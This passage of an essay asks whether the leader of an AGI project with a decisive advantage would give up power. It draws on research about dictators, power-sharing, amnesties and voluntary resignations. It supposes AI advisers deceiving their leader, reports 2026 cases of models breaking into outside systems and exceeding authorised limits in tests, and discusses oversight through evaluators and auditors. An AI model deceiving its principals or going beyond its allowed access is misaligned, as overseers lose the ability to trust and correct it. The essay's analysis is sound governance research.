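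The leader would also need to know whether his AI advisers were deceiving him, and he could not find out by asking them. He could not rely on copies of the same model to check each other either, because they may share the same hidden fault. A careful leader would therefore want people, or AI systems built by someone else, to examine his systems. This is perhaps the best selfish reason for a dominant project to keep outside inspectors. They would protect the leader from his AI systems, but they would not need any power to stop him from using those systems against everyone else.

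### Peace among lieutenants

Insiders threaten dictators more than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32.

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that secrecy causes some of this trouble. Suppose a dictator has promised his allies half the country's oil revenue, and their payment falls from 50 to 30. Revenue may have dropped from 100 to 60, or he may have kept an extra 20 for himself. If the allies can't tell which, they may rebel against a dictator who has kept his word. A council or legislature that meets regularly and sees the accounts makes such mistakes less likely, so both sides gain from it.

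Boix and Svolik tested this against historical cases and data on dictatorships since the Second World War, and found that dictators who ruled with such institutions tended to last longer. The pattern fits their theory, though dictators who already feel secure may also be more willing to set up a legislature.

In their theory, sharing power works only while the allies could credibly rebel, so the institutions become useless or collapse once the dictator is much stronger than the allies. China may be an example. After Mao's death, its leaders divided power among senior party figures and limited presidents to two terms. Xi Jinping gained a much stronger position than his recent predecessors, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe China's government as having gradually removed the restrictions on its paramount leader.

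The council's value also depends on who appoints its members. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni argues that courts and legislatures serve the interests of whoever appoints their members, so a dictator cannot reassure his allies by creating a court and choosing its judges. He does better to let a party control appointments, because his allies can then expect careers that do not depend on his favor. But the political scientist Jack Paine points out that sharing power does not always solve the problem of broken promises, because it also strengthens the people who might overthrow the ruler. A dictator may reasonably leave a general discontented rather than give him command of troops in the capital.

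If the leader of an AGI project had five deputies who each controlled something vital, such as the model weights or the data centres, he would benefit from a council where all six saw the same record of who was using the AI systems and for what. This benefit does not depend on outsiders, and it might grow once the project dominated the world, because the deputies would have more to fight over. It would disappear if the leader could replace the deputies, as it would for the ruler in Myerson's court.

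### When a director has something to gain by saying no

A council restrains a leader only if its members are willing to oppose him. In *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, Bandeira (2024) uses a year-by-year model to ask when legislators who care nothing for the public would do this.

1. The leader may set up a legislature, and he announces a tax.
2. Citizens decide how much to produce. They produce less if they expect him to raise the tax afterwards.
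3. The leader can then propose a higher tax and offer legislators bribes to vote for it.
4. If they reject it, he can give way, or he can pay to crush the legislators who opposed him and collect the tax anyway.
5. Citizens remove any leader who tried to raise the tax, along with the legislators who supported him. One of the surviving opponents takes his place.

A legislator opposes the leader because she might get his job. The leader sets up the legislature out of self-interest too, because citizens who trust his promise produce more for him to tax.

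In an illustrative example, citizens produce 100 a year, the agreed tax is 30, and everyone values each year half as much as the one before. Keeping to that tax is worth 60 to the leader (30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on). Seizing everything once is worth 100, so he will pay up to 40 in bribes. If the legislature has already voted him down, he will lose his job whatever he does, so he compares 100 with this year's tax of 30 and will pay up to 70 to crush his opponents. There are nine legislators, and each costs 20 to crush. His job, starting next year, is worth 30 today, and the members of a successful opposition have equal chances of getting it.

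| Votes needed to raise the tax | Smallest group that can block it | Total bribes needed | Cost of crushing that group | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 30 | 100 | Bribes the legislators |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 45 | 80 | Keeps his promise |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 70 | 60 | Threatens the legislators |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 270 | 20 | Threatens the legislators |

The leader can cheaply buy the votes for a proposal that needs only a few. If a proposal needs nearly all the votes, a few people can block it, but they are few enough for him to crush. Bandeira finds that a rule between these extremes can hold if the legislature is large enough.

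He also finds that open voting usually works better than secret voting. If votes are secret, the leader can offer a small bribe to more legislators than he needs. Each legislator then expects the result to be the same however she votes, so she may as well take the money. For a project's board, this suggests recording how each director votes on any change to the charter and letting staff see the record.

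If AI systems reduced the cost of crushing each opponent from 20 to 5, the leader could crush all nine for 45, and no voting rule would stop him. A legislature of 35 that required 21 votes would still stop him, because the smallest blocking group would have 15 members and cost 75 to crush. But if repression cost him nothing, no legislature would be large enough to stop him. Bandeira assumes this case away as "uninteresting", but it is the case that matters for a project with a total capability gap over its own directors.

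Bandeira also distinguishes strong legislators from weak ones. Weak legislators have no chance of replacing the leader, and he can crush them without losing anything. In the model, no constitution will bind a country's leader if it has too few strong legislators. Directors of an AGI project would be weak in this sense if its systems answered to the chief executive personally, because no director could take over by dismissing him. They would be stronger if control of the systems passed automatically to whomever the board appointed.

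The leader in Bandeira's model also needs citizens to work. Bandeira finds that low productivity makes constitutions harder to sustain, which may help explain why many former colonies in Africa abandoned their first constitutions. In Eswatini, for example, King Sobhuza II set the constitution aside in 1973, less than five years after independence. AI would make production far more efficient, but if machines produced everything, the leader would have no workers to reassure and so no reason to create the legislature.

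### Safety after leaving office

A leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office has a good reason to stay. *Introducing Archigos* (2009), by Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, presents a data set on how leaders since 1875 have lost power and what happened to them within a year. Leaders removed by force have usually faced exile, prison or death, but few of those who left through ordinary procedures have. A ruler might therefore accept independent courts today because he may later need them to protect him from his successor.

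Some countries promise this protection in advance. Ghana's 1992 constitution shields the members of Jerry Rawlings's military government from prosecution, and Rawlings handed power to an opponent in 2001. He also expected to fail if he tried to stay in power, so the amnesty may not have been why he left.

Such promises are hard to keep for decades. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile gave itself an amnesty in 1978. He left the presidency in 1990 but commanded the army until March 1998, which discouraged anyone from prosecuting him. That October, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) found that since his arrest, leaders responsible for atrocities have become much less likely than other leaders to go into exile. International justice may have deterred some crimes, but it has also given these leaders a reason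 to stay in power.

A leader with a decisive advantage would not have to leave office, and if he chose to retire, AI systems loyal to him could protect him. He would therefore have little reason to keep independent courts for his own safety. Amnesties matter more before the advantage is complete. A chief executive who has already defied her board may think that only total victory will keep her out of prison. A government could promise her leniency if she gave back control by a certain date, but the promise might also make other executives less afraid to defy their boards.

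### Help from weaker states

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States restrained itself after 1945 because it wanted other countries to cooperate willingly. Weaker states feared that it would dominate or abandon them. It made both less likely by committing itself to institutions such as NATO, and in return they accepted its leadership. The United States therefore did not have to force its allies to obey, and the institutions could preserve some of its influence after its lead had shrunk. Other governments could trust it more easily because they could watch its politics and lobby its officials.

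Critics think the restraint was slight. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), a review essay on the book, Randall Schweller doubted that the institutions had bound the United States very much and thought that fear of the Soviet Union explained a lot of the cooperation. The United States had a veto at the United Nations and the largest vote at the International Monetary Fund. It helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on the arrangement.

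But the United States did accept some unwelcome decisions. Its forces left France in 1966 when the French government told them to. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 after the government there began reforms that Soviet leaders disliked. This suggests that American restraint was real, at least towards rich allies in Europe.

Even if Ikenberry is right, his explanation gives a dominant project little reason to restrain itself. If AI systems can do the policing, forcing people to obey becomes easy. A project that expects to stay ahead indefinitely does not need institutions to protect it after its decline, and without a rival it does not need allies. Its leader might still want people to admire him freely, which he could not get by force. However, Patell and Guest doubted that this wish would be enough to restrain him, and many dictators have been satisfied with forced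 applause.

### When sharing costs almost nothing

Unlike most of these reasons, generosity becomes easier as a project grows more powerful. Suppose AI makes the world's output a thousand times larger and the project controls all of it. The project could give the rest of the world ten times today's output and still keep 99% of the total.

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that doubling someone's income does the same good whether they are rich or poor. On this assumption, giving up 1% lowers the leader's wellbeing by about 0.01 units. If other people would otherwise have stayed at today's average income, the gift raises their average wellbeing by about 2.3 units. He would make the gift as long as he gave everyone else's average wellbeing at least 0.5% of the weight he gave his own.

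This is probably the most hopeful argument about a total gap, because it needs only a leader who is slightly kind. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough test, and the results are mixed. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, but most of its residents are foreign workers who don't get these benefits. Equatorial Guinea has also had large oil revenues and a small population, but its president's family has become very rich while most of its people have stayed poor. Some of the generosity elsewhere was a response to pressure rather than kindness. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending in 2011, when uprisings were spreading through the Arab world.

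Even the generous oil states have mostly shared money rather than control. Qatar's emir pays for his subjects' hospitals but still chooses the ministers. The leader of an AGI project would probably also share money more readily than control, however rich the project became. Growth would reduce the share of his income needed to fund a hospital, but it would not reduce what he gives up if a safety committee can stop the thing he wants most.

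Sharing income is also easy to reverse. People who live on a project's payments and have no control over its systems would depend every year on the leader's kindness, and then on his successor's. To make their income secure, he would have to give them something he could not take back, such as computers and AI systems strong enough to defend themselves. That might take only a small part of his output, but he would no longer have a decisive advantage.

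### The pauses and promises of 2026

AI companies restrained themselves several times in 2026, though no law required it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of the company's riskier training after its models broke into other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

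These decisions probably cost the companies money, so they are better evidence than a statement of principle. But the companies also had reasons to fear carrying on. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission had begun to investigate the leading companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic was also preparing to go public. A project that no longer feared customers, regulators or investors would have none of these reasons to stop.

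A dominant project might still pause for months to fix an AI system that breaks out of its test environment, because such a system endangers its owner as well as everyone else. The project would also risk less by pausing than a company in 2026 would, because no competitor would overtake it in the meantime. But a leader who pauses until his systems reliably obey him will be harder to stop when he resumes.

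The promise to admit outside evaluators could also restrain the leader. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Like whistleblowers, these evaluators could warn the authorities about a plot. While the authorities can still act, a company has good reason to keep the evaluators because customers and officials may trust it more, but it can revoke their access once it has a decisive advantage.

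On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may help staff and journalists notice if a company dismisses its auditor. The companies signed it while the government could still pass laws, cancel contracts and restrict their chips, so their agreement is weak evidence of what any of them would do if the government could no longer threaten them.

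## Leaders who gave up overwhelming power

A leader whom nobody can threaten, and who has nothing to gain from a safety committee, might still give up power because he thinks it right or is tired of it. The Romans admired Cincinnatus for this. According to the story, Rome made him dictator in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, and he won the war, resigned after about two weeks and went back to his farm. The historian Livy wrote the best-known version more than four centuries later, and most of it is probably legend.

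Some later cases have much better evidence. Judging them means asking whether the leader could have stayed, what he would have risked by staying, and whether he could have taken power back afterwards. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, mentions Rafael Trujillo, who gave up the presidency of the Dominican Republic in 1938 and took it again in 1942. He ruled the country throughout, so he gave up only formal power.

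| Leader | Could he have stayed? | Likely motives | Protection afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulla, Rome, about 80 BC | Yes, at little risk | He had finished his reforms | Loyal veterans, and a law approving his past acts | Former allies undid his main reform within ten years |
| Diocletian, Rome, AD 305 | Perhaps, but he was ill and a colleague may have pressed him | Illness, and hope for an orderly succession | No legal guarantee | Civil wars |
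| George Washington, 1783 | Doubtful, since most of his army had gone home | Republican principle, reputation, wish to go home | Fame and a large estate | Civilians kept control of the army |
| George Washington, 1797 | Yes, for another term | Age, tiredness, fear of setting a bad precedent | The same | Later presidents stopped at two terms until 1940 |
| Jigme Singye Wangchuck, Bhutan, 2006 | Yes, probably for decades | Belief in reform, and the dynasty's long-term safety | His son became king | Elections in 2008, and a constitution that limits the king |
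| Juan Carlos, Spain, 1975–78 | For a time, with growing unrest | Saving the monarchy | A hereditary throne and immunity from prosecution | Democracy, which survived a coup attempt in 1981 |
| Olusegun Obasanjo, Nigeria, 1979 | For a time, with a serious risk of a coup | Keeping the army's promise, and avoiding his predecessors' fate | A seat on an advisory council | The army took power again in 1983 |

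### Rome

Sulla is probably the best example of a man who gave up power he could easily have kept. After he won a civil war in 82 BC, a frightened assembly named him dictator with no time limit and let him kill citizens without trial. He published lists of his enemies and paid people to murder them. Then he enlarged the Senate and stripped the tribunes, who could veto laws on behalf of ordinary citizens, of most of their powers. He resigned the dictatorship and retired to the country after a year as consul. Appian, a later historian, describes him walking around Rome without guards.

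By the time Sulla resigned as dictator, he had killed most of the people who might have opposed him. Tens of thousands of his old soldiers lived on land he had confiscated for them, and they would have lost their farms if his enemies had returned to power. He could probably have raised an army again within weeks, so he gave up less than it seems. He also resigned only after he had remade the state the way he wanted. The leader of an AGI project might do the same, handing back control once nobody could change the things the leader cared about most.

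Sulla died in 78 BC, and his settlement did not last long. In 70 BC Pompey and Crassus, who had both fought for him, restored the tribunes' powers. Romans remembered that a general could capture the city with his own army. Julius Caesar, who did so a generation later, reportedly said that Sulla had not known his political ABC when he resigned.

Diocletian is a less clear example of a leader giving up overwhelming power. He had shared the empire with three other emperors since 293, and he was seriously ill in the winter before he abdicated. The Christian writer Lactantius claims that Galerius, one of the other three, threatened him with civil war unless he stepped down. Lactantius hated both men for persecuting Christians, so he may have invented the threat, but Galerius did have a motive and an army. Maximian, who abdicated on the same day at Diocletian's insistence, tried to take power back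 the following year.

Diocletian himself refused to return when his old colleagues asked him to in 308. Unlike Sulla, he seems to have lost his actual power along with his office. One of the new emperors exiled his daughter Valeria and ignored his requests to send her home, and another killed her and her mother after Diocletian died. Their treatment would have given other leaders a reason not to retire.

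### Washington

George Washington came closest to seizing power in March 1783, when officers at Newburgh, New York, talked of refusing to disband until Congress paid them. He persuaded them to stay loyal. By the time he resigned his commission that December, most of the soldiers had gone home. He admirably gave up the chance to become a dictator, but he had never been one. Thirteen states with their own militias might also have been very hard to rule by force.

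In 1797 Washington could have stayed in office with almost no risk, since he had twice received the vote of every member of the electoral college. But the presidency was a limited office, so he was not giving up overwhelming power. His decision to leave mattered more for the precedent it set. For more than 140 years, a president who wanted a third term knew that other politicians would compare him unfavourably with Washington, whose example became a focal point of the kind Weingast describes.

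### Two kings

Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, had ruled since he was 16 and had no serious rival at home. In 1998 he handed the daily running of the government to ministers elected by the National Assembly. He also insisted that the Assembly should be able to remove a king by a two-thirds vote, although many members did not want this power. He then had officials draft a democratic constitution. He abdicated in 2006, at 51, and Bhutan held its first general election two years later. Under the constitution, kings must retire at 65, and parliament and the voters together can remove one sooner.

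Bhutan is the most encouraging modern case, because its king gave other people a way to remove him while his position was still strong. He argued that a country should not depend on one person who holds power by birth. He may also have wanted to protect his family. India had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, and its king had lost his throne. By 2006 a revolt was close to ending the monarchy in Nepal. Bhutan also relied on India for money and defence, so even a king with complete control at home was far from having a decisive strategic advantage.

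The king had not shown the same restraint toward many of the country's Nepali speakers. Around 1990 his government drove out roughly 100,000 of them, about a sixth of the country's population, and most never got a vote in the new democracy.

Juan Carlos inherited wide powers when the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, and within three years he had given up nearly all of them. According to Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020), he wanted to preserve the monarchy, not Franco's state, and he thought the monarchy needed modern political institutions to survive. His wife's brother had lost the throne of Greece, which served as a warning. When soldiers held parliament at gunpoint in February 1981, Juan Carlos went on television in uniform and ordered the army to obey the constitution.

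Franco held far more power than Juan Carlos ever did, and he kept it until he died at 82. Treisman therefore treats Spain's democracy as partly the result of a mistake by Franco, who believed that everything was "tied up, and well tied" but had chosen an heir who did not share his aims. A leader whose AI systems kept following his instructions after his death would not need to rely on an heir.

### Two soldiers who came back

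Jerry Rawlings of Ghana gave up power twice. He seized it in June 1979 and handed it to an elected president, Hilla Limann, less than four months later. On the last day of 1981 he overthrew Limann, and he ruled for another 19 years. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) cites him as a dictator who became a freely elected president, but he kept power by winning that election, in 1992. He left in 2001 because he could not overcome the term limit.

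Nigeria's Olusegun Obasanjo became military ruler in 1976 after officers murdered his predecessor, Murtala Muhammed, in a failed coup. Muhammed had taken over from General Yakubu Gowon, whom officers overthrew after he postponed the return to civilian rule. Obasanjo kept to the timetable he had inherited and handed over to an elected president in October 1979. People around the world praised him. But he had seen Gowon overthrown after breaking the same promise, and he might not have survived breaking it himself.

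Nigerians elected Obasanjo president in 1999. Near the end of his second term, his supporters tried to change the constitution so that he could run for a third, but the Senate stopped them in 2006. Obasanjo denied wanting a third term, though few Nigerians believed him. If he did want one, he tried to keep power at 69 even though he had given it up at 42. A board choosing the leader of an AGI project could easily give too much weight to one honourable resignation.

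### How leaders usually leave

The famous cases cannot show how often leaders give up power. Goemans and colleagues' Archigos data set covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, with 3,025 records of leaders. About 65% left office in a "regular" manner, 19% left irregularly, mostly through force or the threat of it, and 6% died of natural causes in office. The regular category combines voluntary retirement with term limits and lost elections, so a prime minister who loses a vote and a dictator who gives up absolute power would count as the same kind of exit.

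*Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) fills part of this gap with a data set on leaders who left office legally. It records how each leader left and whether the next one was an heir or a challenger. That would separate retirements from electoral defeats, but it would not show how many of the leaders who retired could have stayed.

Dictators are a better test because they face fewer legal limits. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It records whether each regime that ended did so through force, such as a coup, uprising or invasion, or without it, through an election or a rule change by insiders.

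Force ended more than 80% of *personalist* dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, and more than 60% of those run by a dominant party. Military governments more often ended without force. Officers who hand over power can return to their barracks and keep their careers, but a personalist ruler usually has no organisation to return to. An AGI project whose systems obeyed only its leader would be most like a personalist dictatorship, and personalist rulers have been the least willing to negotiate giving up power.

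Geddes and colleagues also found that nearly three-quarters of the regimes that ended without force gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended by force. They warn that this comparison does not control for other differences between the countries. A dictator may also leave without force because he expects to lose a fight, so the peaceful exits include many that were not free choices.

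### Democracy by mistake

Treisman tried to establish what rulers intended. He started with 316 episodes since 1800 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization, and dropped 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform. For each of the other 270, he wrote a summary from histories, memoirs, diaries and newspapers, and rated how confident he was that the ruler had chosen democracy or had made a mistake that led to it. He counts a choice as a mistake if another available option would have given the ruler a better chance of getting what he wanted.

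| How democracy came about | Average share of cases | Range across the eight definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler chose it | 23% | 14–31% |
| The ruler lost power despite making no clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| The ruler made at least one important mistake | 74% | 67–85% |

The mistakes varied widely. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought Britain would not fight. Augusto Pinochet called a referendum in Chile that he was sure he would win. When he lost, he reportedly demanded a state of emergency, but the rest of the junta refused. In Haiti, Jean-Claude Duvalier provoked riots by televising his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country.

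Even 23% overstates how many rulers gave up power freely. In about two-thirds of the deliberate cases, none of the five theories that Treisman tested could explain the ruler's choice, and the other reasons Treisman gives include foreign occupation and international pressure. Most autocrats also never oversee a transition to democracy. Geddes and colleagues find that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to one. Multiplying this share by the 23% suggests that at most about 6% of leadership changes involved a deliberate choice of democracy. This estimate is very rough, because the two studies cover different periods and define democracy differently, but a more careful one would probably still be low.

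Treisman's study has two weaknesses. Mistakes are easy to find in hindsight, particularly since he counts decisions that made sense given what the ruler knew. He tried to limit this bias by having an assistant classify 14 of the cases separately, and she agreed with him on 13. The study also covers only countries that democratized. Dictators who stayed in power must have made mistakes too, so his figures do not show how much a mistake raises the chance of democracy, and he does not claim they do.

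If Treisman is even roughly right, a decisive strategic advantage would close the most common route out of dictatorship. A dictator with a 5% chance each year of making a mistake that removes him from power will probably fall within 14 years. If AI advisers reduced the risk to 0.5%, he would have an even chance of lasting almost 140 years. Most of the mistakes Treisman describes were also fatal only because someone could take advantage of them. Galtieri fell because Britain could send a navy to retake the Falklands, and Pinochet because his colleagues could refuse to help him overturn the referendum he had lost. A leader with no opponents could ignore such a result and stay in power.

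### Ruling parties that expected to win

Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that some ruling parties in Asia accepted democracy because they were strong. A party can accept democracy and still govern as long as it keeps winning elections. In their summary on the website Good Authority, they write that the governing parties of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia could have resisted reform but were confident that they would not lose power.

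Taiwan is a strong example of a ruling party giving up overwhelming power. The Kuomintang had ruled under martial law for decades, during which the island grew rich. The party lifted martial law in 1987 and went on to hold competitive elections, which it kept winning until it lost the presidency in 2000. It accepted that defeat and won the presidency back in 2008.

Treisman explains the same countries differently. He lists Taiwan's president Lee Teng-hui and Indonesia's B. J. Habibie among leaders whose own side came to see them as traitors, and notes that furious party veterans later expelled Lee. He thinks South Korea's rulers probably made concessions because they feared a revolution. Indonesia looks like a poor example of strength, since President Suharto had just resigned amid riots and an economic collapse, and his party won only 22% of the vote in 1999. Slater and Wong's account fits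 Taiwan much better than Indonesia, although both explanations may be partly true in Taiwan. A confident party may have let Lee begin reforms that he meant to take further than its veterans wanted.

Singapore's ruling party has been at least as dominant as the Kuomintang was, but it has never allowed an election it had a serious chance of losing. A review of Slater and Wong's *From Development to Democracy* describes authoritarian strength as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of transition to democracy.

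Michael Miller, a political scientist quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), thinks rulers are most likely to democratize when they would lose little power by doing so, either because they are already weak or because they expect to stay strong afterwards. For example, a ruling party might have a 70% chance of still governing in ten years if it remains a dictatorship and 60% if it holds free elections. Democratizing would lower its chance by only 10 points, and it would gain respect abroad and less unrest at home. A leader with a decisive advantage might have a 99% chance of keeping power if he does nothing. If his chance under democracy were also 60%, he would give up 39 points, and he wouldn't need the respect or the calm.

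Such a leader might still be popular enough to feel sure of winning an election, especially if AI had made everyone rich. But elections would limit his power only if he had to leave office after losing. When the Kuomintang lost the 2000 election, Taiwan had courts, opposition politicians and a conscript army, and it depended on American support, so the party would have taken a large risk by refusing to give up the presidency. In an AGI project, control of the AI systems would have to pass to someone else before the first election, or the leader could ignore the result.

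### What the famous cases can support

Writers who want to show that power does not always corrupt usually mention Washington or Cincinnatus, and this repetition suggests how few examples there are. Rome had dozens of emperors in the three centuries before Diocletian, and he was the first to retire by choice. Leaders who considered resigning but stayed are also forgotten more easily than those who resigned, because staying in power is not unusual.

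Most of the leaders in the table were also responding to some pressure. Diocletian was ill, Obasanjo might have faced a coup, and Juan Carlos might have lost his throne. These cases are therefore better evidence that other people can make leaving sensible than that powerful people leave without pressure. Sulla and the king of Bhutan faced the least pressure, but Sulla kept an army within reach and the king left a small country to his son.

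None of these leaders held a decisive advantage, and neither did the United States during its nuclear monopoly. As a result, nobody knows how a leader would behave if he could keep all his power for as long as he lived. Past rulers knew they would age and someone would eventually replace them, so they could give up only the last part of their time in power. Sulla may have had little more than a year to live when he retired. A leader would give up far more by stepping down if AI could greatly extend his life or keep his instructions in force after his death.

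Some leaders have given up overwhelming power. The historical record is consistent with a small minority of people being willing to do so, and an AGI project might be lucky enough to have one of them in charge.

### Whether power changes its holder

A leader who means to hand back power may change his mind once he has it. Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues tested whether power has this effect in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In games played for real money, leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, choosing between options that helped the group and options that gave the leader more but reduced the group's total earnings.

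In the first study, with 478 people, leaders were more corrupt if they had more followers, and also if they had more discretion over what to impose on them. In the second, with 240 people, the experimenters tracked leaders over time and measured their personality and hormones. Honest people made fewer harmful decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders who started with high testosterone.

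The finding about honesty is the most worrying one for an AGI project, because a board would look for an honest leader. But part of the effect might come from temptation rather than a change of character, since a leader with more followers has more to take, and one with more discretion has more ways to take it. Someone who steals only when the sums are large may have had the same character all along. The danger for a board is similar either way, because good behaviour in a junior post would not show how someone would behave at the top.

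The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a related experiment. The researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best score for leadership, then made half of them "boss" of a group task with control over the rewards and gave the others equal control. The published paper, Mead (2018), proposes that narcissism links power to corruption. Power increased participants' sense of entitlement, mainly among those with high testosterone. This supports the general idea but does not replicate the earlier study, because the task and measures were different.

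Findings about hormones and power deserve caution. A well-known 2010 experiment appeared to show that standing in a dominant posture for two minutes raises testosterone, but a larger 2015 study of 200 people found no such effect. Taking a few dollars from strangers in a laboratory is also very different from refusing to give up control of a country. The experiments give some reason to doubt a leader's promises about his later behavior, but history gives a stronger reason.

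In other work, Treisman finds that reform-minded autocrats tend either to democratize or to lose power fairly soon, so few long-serving rulers are reformers. Autocrats also become less active after their first year. A leader who says he needs control of an AGI project only until the emergency is over may be sincere, but outsiders should be less confident each year that he will give it up. An early deadline for returning control would therefore be better than a late one, provided somebody could still insist on it.

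### Choosing someone who would let go

Several of the leaders who gave up the most power had not fought their way to the top. Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited his throne as a boy, Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and Obasanjo took over after his predecessor was assassinated. Sulla and Diocletian are exceptions, and the group is too small to prove anything. One plausible explanation for the pattern is that contests for power favour people who want it badly, while inheritance and accident also give it to people who do not.

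Leaders of AGI companies mostly gain their positions through competition. A founder has to raise billions of dollars, recruit scarce researchers and keep ahead of rivals, and someone who readily gives way to others is unlikely to manage all of that. The same competition may reward people who believe that only they can be trusted with AGI. Such a leader could be harder to remove than a cynic who might accept a luxurious retirement, because he would think that leaving endangered humanity.

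A board could look for candidates who have given up authority before. Suppose that 20% of candidates would hand back overwhelming power, and that 60% of those candidates have a record of stepping aside, compared with 20% of the rest. A candidate with such a record would then have a 43% chance of being someone who would hand power back, which is more than twice the original chance but still less than half. Once candidates learned what the board was looking for, ambitious ones would start giving up posts they did not much want in order to build such a record.

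Boards can do more by changing what the job offers. If the chief executive serves a fixed term, cannot choose her successor and never has sole access to the AI systems, the post will attract fewer people who want to rule and give less power to those who get it anyway. These limits may also deter some very capable candidates, and a company that fears its competitors may not accept that loss. The king of Bhutan could weaken his own office partly because nobody was competing with him for it.
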